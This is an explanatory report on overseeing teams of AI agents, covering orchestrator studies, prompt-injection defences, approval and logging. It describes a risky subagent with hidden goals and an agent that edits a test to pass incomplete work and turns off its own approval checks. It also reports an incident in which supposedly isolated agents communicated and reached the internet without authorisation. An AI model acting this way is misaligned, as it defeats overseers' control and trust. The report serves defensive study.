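An orchestrator has to decide which subagents do the work, which check it and whose advice to follow. It may have little information about them beyond the names the harness displays. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how these names affect its decisions.

Each task had four subagents. One had a private goal to ignore a danger, carry out an attack or seek more authority, and the other three worked in the user's interest. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so it had to choose a subagent to act. Labels could give the name of a subagent's model, its tier (a company's leading model or a cheaper one), or whether it belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator. These labels were hidden, true or false.

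Eight models served as orchestrators: GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, Kimi K3 and K2.6, GLM-5.2 and 4.7, and MiniMax M3 and M2.5. The researchers collected 27,826 valid runs in the OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi harnesses. Another language model scored the runs. The table gives the share of OpenCode tasks in which the risky subagent gained each form of influence.

| Influence of the risky subagent | Label | True | False |
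|---|---|---|---|
| It is in the first call | Tier | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| It is in the first call | Model name | 21.9% | 33.5% |
| It receives part of the work (scope) | Family | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| It receives part of the work (scope) | Model name | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| The orchestrator obtains its response | Family | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Its response governs execution | Family | 18.1% | 25.3% |

Labels can also affect verification. In one run, a user asked for more disk space, and an installed clean-up program would have deleted far too much. The orchestrator let a subagent with a false same-family label run the program, while the real same-family subagent only inspected it. A third subagent checked the action after the files were gone. In OpenCode as a whole, an independent check came before the action in 46.8% of tasks, compared with 19.0% in OpenClaw.

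The difference between the columns may not come entirely from the labels, because the researchers sometimes also changed the models behind them. In one published example, the true tier labels belonged to a mixed group of models, and the false ones to four copies of the cheaper MiniMax M2.5. Each scenario had 63 tasks, which is seven label settings times three risky goals times three rules on how many subagents to consult. That is too few to also test every label setting with every group of models.

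When one subagent contradicted another's risky response, Mao and colleagues found that orchestrators still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases, averaged over 16 combinations of model and harness. The paper lists only 760 runs, under 3% of the total, in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. The finding suggests that orchestrators handle disagreement badly, but it doesn't show that they obey a risky subagent in most tasks.

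### Marking where content came from

The simplest way to mark outside text is to put a label around it in the prompt, but this works only if the model respects the label. Peters-Gill and colleagues' system, multi-CaMeL, enforces the distinction in software. Each request to a subagent has two parts:

query_agent(message, variables)

The message contains only trusted instructions. Anything that came from a tool has to go into the variables, which the subagent's planning model cannot read. The researchers tried 949 attacks on each model, with the following success rates:

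| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **12.9%** | **0.2%** | **0.0%** |

Securing each agent provides most of the protection and causes most of the loss in completed tasks. On AssetOpsBench, the benchmark with industrial data, CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Agents with CaMeL have to write their plan before they see any data, so they cannot add a step when they discover something unexpected.

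For a newer model, this is a large drawback to accept for stopping attacks that rarely worked in the test anyway. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero does not show that the model would resist an attacker who adapts.

Multi-CaMeL's current software can miss some indirect ways that outside data influences a value. In the museum example, the party could still end up on the calendar as a sixth item in the list of visits, because the plan already includes adding listed items.

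### Typed reports

Another defence is to stop subagents from sending free text to the agent that acts. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which subagents can send only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can contain a new instruction. The paper's shopping agent never reads customer reviews. A separate model that cannot take actions reads each review and returns two scores, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is.

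Jacob and colleagues report that no attacks succeeded in three case studies on shopping, scheduling and fixing software faults. They describe the agents' usefulness as "strong, non-trivial". The method blocks instructions but doesn't block false claims, so a false review can still raise a product's score.

How much information is lost depends on the task. A table of museums' ticket prices and weekly closing days loses almost nothing, because a price is a number and a closing day is one of seven choices. A comparison of the museums' exhibitions would lose most of its content. Developers also have to decide in advance which answers are possible, which is difficult when an orchestrator invents its subtasks during the run.

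### Checking before an action

Checks are most useful before an action that nobody can undo. In Mao and colleagues' runs, once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. They also looked at tasks where all four subagents reported and one contradicted another. In these, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, and in 56.5% if it corrected it afterwards.

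The researchers tested three defences with MiniMax M3 as the orchestrator: hiding the labels, certifying them as genuine, and requiring a check before any change to the files. Lower scores are better in every row.

| Harness | Measure | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels certified | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Final harm | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| | Loss of usefulness | 14.8 | 13.1 | 14.0 | 9.8 |
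| | Seconds per task | 153 | 270 | 266 | 341 |
| OpenClaw | Final harm | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| | Loss of usefulness | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 | 43.9 |
| | Seconds per task | 285 | 287 | 269 | 370 |
| Pi | Final harm | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |
| | Loss of usefulness | 17.7 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| | Seconds per task | 132 | 160 | 139 | 187 |

Checking first made the agents more useful in all three harnesses, but it took 30% to 123% more time and hardly changed the final harm. Mao and colleagues prefer hiding the labels, which improved 20 of 24 results across their eight measures of vulnerability, though final harm rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Certifying the labels increased harm in all three, perhaps because a genuine label doesn't show whether the subagent's advice is safe.

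A check by another language model can fail if that model reads the same hostile text or relies on the same report. For some actions, ordinary software can do the check instead. The harness could store the five museums from the user's original request and reject any calendar entry for something else. This would keep the anniversary party off the calendar, however convincingly a subagent described it. It would also block a useful entry that the user forgot to mention, such as the train journey, until the user approved it.

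## What can a user see, approve and stop?

A user can usually see a plan or task list, part of the agents' work and the finished result. Some products also ask the user to approve certain actions and let them take over during the run. Checking everything a large team of agents does would take more than a working day, so vendors ask the user to approve a few actions and leave the rest to the agents or an automated check.

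### What the products show

OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, which can use a browser on a separate cloud computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains how the user follows and controls that browser. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* describes a live view of the whole team of agents. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model checks each tool call in place of the user and sorts it as safe or risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) sets out the rules.

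| | What the user can watch | When the product asks the user | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Progress in the conversation; the live browser | Before opening a new website (by default), at sign-in, and before payments, bookings and similar commitments | Take over the browser, or stop the task |
| Kimi's Agent Swarm | The task list, and subagents as they start and work | The help page mentions no approvals | Follow-up messages; the help page mentions no way to stop one subagent |
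| Claude Code in auto mode | Proposed plans, and questions during the run | When the classifier blocks an action and Claude finds no safer route | Interrupt, or return to manual approval |

Claude Code also goes back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session. Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and on 22 October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps.

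Manus let its early users open a web version of the programming tool VS Code and watch the code appear. During the beta, heise online found that users could do little there except look.

A research prototype offers more control than any of these. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Magentic-One in which the user edits the plan before anything runs, watches the browser live and can take it over at any moment. A marker shows which of several tasks is waiting for an answer. The agents within a task act one at a time, so a single live view covers the whole team, whereas subagents working in parallel on separate machines would each need their own view.

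### Why nobody can check every action

Suppose that 100 subagents take 40 actions each, and the user spends ten seconds on every action:

100 × 40 × 10 seconds = 40,000 seconds ≈ 11 hours

The total of 4,000 actions is about what Moonshot AI advertises for one swarm task. In ten seconds, a user can read a short command but can't compare a ticket price with the museum's website.

Most of these actions are searches and page views that can do little damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls its customers' agents make are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the user would have to review 32 of the 4,000 actions, which would take about five minutes. But Claude made the estimate, nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and a reversible action can still do harm. The system also needs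 a filter to pick out the irreversible actions, and the user never sees any that the filter misses.

### What the final summary can hide

Kimi's subagents pass only their key conclusions to the orchestrator, so the user reads a summary of summaries. The user can tell whether the answer has the right form and whether the figures look plausible, but may not be able to see which searches failed, which values are estimates or what the agents assumed.

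*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes users missing a system's estimates and assumptions. Twelve employees of a large technology company asked Magentic-UI how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six attempts, the system could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. The system also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two participants noticed this, one because the system asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

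The same system assumed that visitors to the Seattle Children's Museum did live in Washington. The museum lists all its prices on one page, whereas the aquarium's website has a box that residents must tick. If twenty subagents collected prices this way, the finished spreadsheet could mix resident and non-resident prices with no sign that it had done so.

A detailed log would not always help. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes, and the log recorded three items in the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two items.

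### Approving the plan

A user who reads the plan first can correct a misunderstanding before the agents act on it. People seem to read plans, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of them but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. Users may reject a plan for reasons other than danger. Magentic-UI's participants mostly edited plans to add their own preferences.

Mozannar and colleagues also measured how much a well-informed user could contribute. They had a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA and gave it a human-written plan for each. The system got 30.3% right alone and 51.9% with the simulated user, although it asked for help during the run in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so some of the improvement came from it answering the questions itself. A real user might contribute less than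 the simulated one because people get bored.

With parallel subagents, the user may approve a plan as brief as "find the prices at twenty museums" without seeing the twenty task briefs, and the orchestrator may write more briefs after the first reports come back. Magentic-UI prompts the user for approval again whenever it changes the plan. Some study participants found this excessive when they had requested the change themselves, and several wanted the new plan to show what had changed.

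### Approving risky actions

Asking the user to approve an action just before it happens can prevent a mistaken payment or deletion if the user reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

Anthropic commissioned a study of this with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on programming tasks in a test environment and answered permission prompts along the way. At one point the software replaced a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

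| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had reviewed whatever the classifier allowed, they would have caught only six more commands and missed 110. They also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The user in the calculation above would reach the fiftieth prompt in less than nine minutes, with almost eleven hours still to go.

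The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so the 13.6% may be too low for a careful owner of important data. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells long unattended runs. Its *Running auto mode in production* claims that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval does not work, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent tests.

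Manual approval was often a formality before the change. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

The study tested approval in individual coding sessions. In a team, purchases that are each too small to need approval can add up to a large sum. If a user wants to approve any purchase above €50 and twenty subagents each buy a €45 ticket, the team spends €900 without triggering a prompt. The harness would have to add up the spending of all the subagents to catch this.

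### Interrupting the run

Interruption works when the user notices a problem in time to correct it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rely on interruption more as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

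Anthropic explains this by saying that experienced users monitor the agent instead of approving its actions. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in 17% they interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures therefore show how people steer a programming agent more than how often they prevent harm. They also date from before auto mode became the default, and the study does not report separately on sessions with subagents.

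An agent can also stop itself to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In a hierarchy, a subagent's question may go to the orchestrator, which can answer it without telling the user.

Live views help less as the team grows. If a user looks at each of 100 subagents for ten seconds, one round takes nearly 17 minutes, and a subagent with a three-minute task will usually have finished before the user reaches it. Many of Magentic-UI's participants preferred to leave tasks in the background rather than watch, and one said that constant watching "defeats the whole purpose". Such users depend on the system to alert them when something goes wrong.

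### Inspecting the result

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make finished work easier to check. Their new display for Magentic-UI lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marks each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and links all of these to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They saw four answers with the old display and four with the new one.

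| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages. People worked faster with the new display but caught no more errors, and they were more confident when they were wrong. One reason may be the green tick beside each requirement. The researchers prepared the marks by hand from the agent's account, so requirements the agent falsely claimed to have met also got a tick.

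In an earlier trial of three displays, people often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. They spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. But each display came with different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

In these experiments, the team's agents acted in turn, and participants reviewed one finished task at a time. The aquarium study comes closer to parallel work because participants ran three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts they completed, 16 ended in a wrong result. *Magentic-UI* appears to report the same twelve sessions, with the same tasks and several of the same quotations, so the two papers do not count as separate evidence. Neither paper shows how well a person can supervise dozens of subagents.

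A user who checks only a sample of a large result can easily miss rare errors. If 5 of 100 rows in a spreadsheet are wrong and the user checks 10 at random, there is a 58% chance of finding none of the errors. The user also can't tell from a correct spreadsheet what else the subagents did, such as opening an account at a museum's online shop.

### What "stop" does

Suppose twenty subagents each email a museum to ask for a group price, and the user presses stop after twelve emails have gone out. The harness can cancel the five subagents that have not started. The other three are still sending their emails, some of which may arrive even if the subagent never receives a confirmation. The twelve emails already sent remain in the museums' inboxes, and the user can withdraw those requests only by writing again. To do that, the user needs a list of what each subagent had already done.

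To stop a team completely, the harness has to prevent the orchestrator from starting more subagents, end every subagent's loop and shut down any programs still running on their machines. If it ends only the orchestrator's loop, the subagents may keep running and costing money. Magentic-UI can pause its whole team and resume it when the user sends a message. OpenAI promised that users who stopped a task in the old ChatGPT agent would receive partial results. On its current help page, OpenAI advises users to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site, but does not explain what happens to an action already under way.

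Closing the laptop does not stop the cloud browser, which pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. ChatGPT Work can also repeat a task on a schedule, so a user who stops one run should check whether another is scheduled.

A stopped machine may still hold data. heise online found that Manus could read the files of a stopped sandbox from another sandbox on the same account. This helped the testers, who had run out of room in the first task, but it also means that the next task may be able to read a private document from an earlier one.

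### What the user pays

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists the limits of the withdrawn product, such as 40 messages a month on the Plus plan. Only the message that started a task counted toward the limit, so users knew in advance how much of their allowance a task would use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) explains that ChatGPT Work instead uses more of the plan's allowance for tasks that take more work.

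Under this kind of pricing, the user pays when an orchestrator starts too many subagents. Administrators of ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans can set spending limits for a whole workspace, a group or one person. These limits protect the monthly budget. A user who wants to cap one report at €5 would need a limit for that task, which OpenAI does not mention in its announcement.

### What stays on the remote machine

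ChatGPT's cloud browser does not use the passwords, cookies or open tabs of the user's own browser. When a site requires a sign-in, the user types the password into a separate form. OpenAI states that the model cannot see the password and that ChatGPT does not store it. The browser stays signed in for future tasks until the session expires or the user deletes the site's cookies in the settings, so someone who signed in to an online bank for one task should delete the bank's cookies afterwards.

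Other records remain besides cookies. The old ChatGPT agent kept its browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted the chat, and OpenAI then had up to 90 days to remove them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* says that OpenAI may store messages and task context in the cloud even when the work runs on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists further records for agents that companies build in ChatGPT, including the agents' messages, details of their calls to connected services, and the files they produce. Many of these records may remain after a user deletes a finished report.

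### Who is responsible for an error

Suppose a subagent buys museum tickets for the wrong day. The user may have given the wrong date, the orchestrator may have left the date out of the brief, the subagent may have clicked on the wrong day, or the museum's website may have changed the day. To find out which happened, the user needs a record that connects the purchase with the request, the brief and the page where the subagent bought the tickets.

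With ChatGPT agent, an employer's compliance logs contained the conversation but not the individual actions. OpenAI states that the logs for ChatGPT Work now cover actions as well. These logs are for organisations, so a private customer has to rely mainly on the conversation and the files.

Vendors expect users to check the work. OpenAI tells them to review sensitive steps and important results, and Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiments above suggest that many people will miss errors even when they look for them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that showing users a list of steps and summaries creates "an illusion of accountability".

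A confirmation can make this worse for the user. If the prompt reads only "Buy five tickets for €90?", a click on "yes" makes it look as if the user accepted the wrong date too. Showing the date beside the user's original request would give the user a fair chance to notice the mistake and make it clearer afterwards what they had agreed to.

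## What must a developer log, limit and answer for?

A developer should be able to trace any subagent's action back to the user's request. Software should enforce the most important limits, because a model can fail to follow a limit in its prompt. Laws and official guidance cover parts of this but largely leave open how the companies that provide the model, the harness and the virtual machine should share liability for a mistake.

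### Tracing a purchase back to the request

In the earlier case of museum tickets for the wrong day, if every agent used the user's login, the museum's records show only that the user bought them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), therefore recommends giving each agent a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically. The identity should be tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and the record should show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. Many current login systems are designed for a single individual, so they don't work well with agents that start other agents.

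To reconstruct a run, a developer needs to record:

- each agent's identity, its parent, and the versions of its model and harness;
- the full task brief and every later message between agents;
- the agent's permissions, and any change to them during the run;
- every tool call, with its input and result;
- every change to a file, including which version the agent started from.

The log of an invented run might look like this. A0 is the orchestrator, and A1 and A2 are subagents.

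| Event | Who | Caused by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | – | Asks for five tickets for Saturday, 17 October, for at most €100 |
| 2 | A0 | 1 | Asks A1 to find the museum's Saturday hours and ticket price |
| 3 | A1 | 2 | Reports that the museum opens at 10:00 and a ticket costs €15 |
| 4 | A0 | 1, 3 | Tells A2 to "buy five tickets for Saturday at €15" and gives it access to the ticket shop |
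| 5 | A2 | 4 | Selects 10 October in the shop |
| 6 | A2 | 5 | Pays €75 |

The developer starts at event 6 and follows the third column back through events 5 and 4 to event 1. The user gave the date, the orchestrator left it out of the brief, and A2 chose the wrong Saturday. If the brief had contained the date, the developer would look for the fault in A2 or on the shop's website.

Event 4 has two causes because the orchestrator also used A1's report. A log that recorded only each agent's parent would omit this link, since A1 is not A2's parent. Recording such links would also show how a hostile sentence from a web page reached an agent that never opened the page.

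A trace shows what information an agent had, but it does not prove which part of it led to the agent's choice. The developer can test this by repeating event 5 on a copy of the shop, ten times with the original brief and ten times with the date added. If A2 chooses the wrong Saturday six times without the date and never with it, the omission is the likely cause. One run of each would prove little, because an agent's choices vary from run to run.

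If the log recorded file versions, a developer could also trace the lost price correction described earlier to the second subagent, which saved a table based on version 1 when version 2 already existed.

### Keeping the record complete

A developer also needs to know which rules were in force at each moment. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to change files, then turns off the approval requirement for that tool. Each step may look minor, but together they give the agent more power and weaken the checks on it.

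Gertler and colleagues propose making such a sequence visible by recording the harness's configuration at the start and end of every run, and each important change in between. Each change record would name who requested the change, who authorised it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it. According to their illustrative entry for a 2025 version of Claude Code, the product did not produce these records itself, but a developer could partly reconstruct them from session logs and file comparisons.

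The system's version matters even when no agent changes anything. Anthropic cannot update all its running Research agents at once without breaking some of them, so it moves traffic gradually from the old version to the new one. During the change, two users who ask the same question on the same afternoon may get different versions.

An agent that can edit the log can hide its mistakes. IMDA recommends storing records of failures so that nobody can delete them, and Gertler and colleagues want the harness to add entries to storage that the agents cannot write to. Numbering the entries also helps to reveal deletions. These measures don't reveal actions that the harness never logged, but comparing the log with an independent record can. If the museum shop lists six orders and the log lists five, the developer knows to look for a purchase missing from the log.

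### Tracing without reading conversations

Anthropic added full tracing to its Research system after users complained that agents were "not finding obvious information". Its engineers could not tell whether the agents had written poor search queries, chosen bad sources or run into failing tools. The traces let them find the causes and fix them systematically.

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's wider monitoring covers how agents make decisions and interact, but not the contents of individual conversations. With this kind of data, a developer can see that a lead agent started 50 subagents or that one subagent called the same tool 30 times. The developer probably would not find the missing date in the ticket example, because the brief produces the same pattern of calls with or without the date.

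A developer could store the contents separately for a limited time and open them only when a user reports a problem. This would let the developer trace individual mistakes, but anyone who broke into the store could read private conversations. IMDA adds that teams of agents are more likely to log sensitive data unintentionally.

Another option is to keep the data away from the agents. In one of IMDA's case studies, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 describes a payroll agent that never receives salaries or bank details. Protected hardware does the calculations, and the agent sees only reference numbers and the reasons for any warnings. The agent's messages therefore contain no salaries to leak, but an investigator would need access to the protected system to check a payment. This works for payroll because the agent, unlike one that answers a customer's email, does not need to read the private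 data.

### Limits in software and limits in the prompt

Like Gertler and colleagues, IMDA prefers enforced rules to instructions in a prompt, so it would block a tool rather than tell an agent not to use it. The harness can enforce part of each limit, but part still depends on the model's judgment.

| What the limit bounds | What the harness can enforce | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
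| Number of subagents | Refuse to start more | Giving each one useful work |
| Depth of the hierarchy | Withhold the delegation tool from the lowest level | Choosing subtasks of a suitable size |
| Tokens | Count the whole team's use and refuse further model calls | Saving enough of the budget for the final answer |
| Time | End the loops and shut down the machines | Saving usable results before the deadline |
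| Network destinations | Block every address that is not on a list | Not sending private data to a permitted site |
| Spending | Check each payment against a shared balance | Buying the right thing |
| Irreversible actions | Withhold the tool or require approval | Recognising when an ordinary click has a permanent effect |

Depth needs its own limit because the number of agents can grow very quickly. If each agent may start b subagents and the hierarchy has d levels below the orchestrator, the largest possible number of agents is:

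1 + b + b² + … + b^d

If each agent starts ten subagents, one level of subagents gives a team of 11 agents, two levels give 111, and three give 1,111. If each agent may use 100,000 tokens, the three-level team could use about 111 million. The harness therefore needs a budget for the whole team as well as limits per agent.

Agents working in parallel can overspend a shared budget. Suppose a team has spent €180 of its €200, and twenty subagents each try to buy a €15 ticket. If all twenty check the balance at once, each check returns €20, every purchase goes ahead, and the team's spending reaches €480. To prevent this, the harness has to reserve the money as part of the check. The first check then reserves €15 and leaves €5, which is too little for the other nineteen to buy a ticket.

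Terminal 3 limits both an agent's spending and its authority. Before each monthly payroll, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that lists the employee records it may use and the maximum total transfer. The hardware blocks anything outside those bounds and logs the attempt. The spending limit restricts the size of a mistake, but a wrong payment below the maximum could still go through.

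Irreversible actions are harder to limit because the harness may not detect them. A tool named "send_email" is easy to block, but a browser agent can send the same email by clicking a button, and the harness may not distinguish that click from any other. Dayos, a company that automates office work, sets limits by type of request instead. According to IMDA's case study, the Dayos agent handles about 60% of internal IT requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

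The agent also reads each request and judges how urgent and complex it is. If it mistakes a security change for a password reset, the rule for security changes may never apply. It would be safer if the agent also had no tools or credentials for security changes, however it classified the request.

Some instructions have to stay in the prompt because software can count searches but can't reliably tell when an agent has enough evidence or whether a source is good. IMDA accepts that a model may be the best check for risks that fixed rules cannot define, such as harmful content. It recommends adding monitoring or human review where a limit is unreliable, and refusing actions by default when the person who should approve them can't be reached.

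### Faults that appear only in the group

Every subagent can stay within its limits while the team as a whole causes harm. Imagine 100 subagents that may each open 30 pages a minute on the same museum's website. A test of any one of them would find nothing wrong, but together they can send 3,000 requests a minute, which might overload the site. If each of n agents has a limit L, and the website can handle C requests, the individual limits guarantee safety only when:

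n · L ≤ C

A group of agents can also fail because their goals conflict. IMDA gives the example of a customer service agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks large refunds to protect revenue. Both agents do their jobs, but the company breaks its promise to the customer. Agents can also pass an invented stock figure from one to the next until the company orders far too many goods. Pricing agents at different companies might settle on higher prices without being told to cooperate. Researchers have studied this with simpler pricing algorithms and are now studying it with language models.

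IMDA therefore recommends testing agents individually and together, including what happens to the others when an attacker takes over one of them. In the museum example, a tester could make one subagent report a false price and see whether the orchestrator detects it. The test should cover the whole run, from the plan to the last tool call, not only the finished spreadsheet.

One of IMDA's case studies describes such a test. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, examined a system that answers questions about the business of City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. The testers used seven accounts with different access rights across four areas of the business. They logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about information those accounts were not allowed to see, such as a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those authorised users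 received. Testing the whole system matters because an orchestrator could pass on a figure even if every database checked access correctly.

Records of the agents' reasoning can help explain a failed test. In a trial by Google and several Singapore government agencies, an agent filling in social assistance applications often included personal details that the form did not need. In its written reasoning, the agent sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to pass on everything. This suggested to the testers that it needed more specific instructions. But IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so a developer should check the explanation by changing the instruction and repeating the test.

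Repeated runs are also necessary because some faults are rare. If a team goes wrong in one of every 200 runs, a developer needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. At the $3.75 per run assumed earlier, that would cost $2,250 for one type of task. IMDA also advises developers to define in advance which changes, such as a new model, require a new review.

Developers also need to check which agents communicate with one another in practice. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident for METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. OpenAI had not given this group an orchestrator, but one agent took on the role and assigned work to others. Developers therefore have to compare their diagram of the intended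 topology with the connections the agents actually make.

### What OpenAI changed

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June. A log is of little use unless its warnings reach someone who can stop the run.

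OpenAI has responded with clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Automated alerts now page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

If 100 agents each take one action every ten seconds, they take 18,000 actions before the thirty-minute deadline. OpenAI aims to eventually have software shut down severe cases automatically. That would be much faster, but a false alarm could stop thousands of legitimate tasks, so the company would need a very accurate monitor.

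OpenAI also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning and had not covered the evaluations involved in the incident. It now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the more capable Astra class, it requires monitoring of all tool use. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring methods used in its investigation with the incident in mind, and a future problem may look different.

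OpenAI is also restricting what agents can reach by moving untrusted code into more isolated sandboxes and adding network controls, so that one compromised program does not give access to the internet. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that the company paused research in which models could run code or use tools with a route to the internet, and reviewed each workload before allowing it to resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities.

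OpenAI trains some models to delegate and exchange messages, and it believes that unauthorised cooperation began when models used these skills in settings where they were supposed to work alone. If that is right, training a model for teamwork can also lead it to cooperate without authorisation, which a test of authorised teamwork would miss. OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stop safely when a task is impossible.

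These are all the company's own descriptions, and several refer to work still in progress. METR wants outside researchers to investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what they would need to establish, including which models and safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. They would also judge whether the developer's planned changes address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower one.

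### What the rules require

The EU AI Act requires similar records for high-risk systems. Gertler and colleagues point to Article 11 and Annex IV, which require technical documentation of how the components fit together, how the provider tested them, and which changes it planned in advance. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk under the Act, but a team of agents that collects museum prices would probably fall outside these duties.

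Colorado's SB 26-189 requires developers to document automated technology that materially influences consequential decisions. California and South Korea have transparency or reporting rules for certain systems and companies. These laws differ in scope and starting date, and Gertler and colleagues found none that requires a standard record of the harness. A provider might therefore document a recruitment system as a whole and still be unable to show which brief a subagent received or whether its permissions changed during the run.

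Official American work on agents has so far focused on standards rather than binding rules. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST asked for comments on the security of agents by 9 March, and on their identity and authorisation by 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury says the identity project may lead to a demonstration of how existing login and access standards could work for agents that use several databases and services. Even so, NIST's work often influences what regulators expect and what customers demand in contracts.

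Singapore's framework deals with teams of agents more directly. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), dates the first version to 22 January 2026. IMDA published a revised version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The revised version covers hierarchical teams and recommends fixed message formats, limited shared memory and a central register of every agent's identity and permissions.

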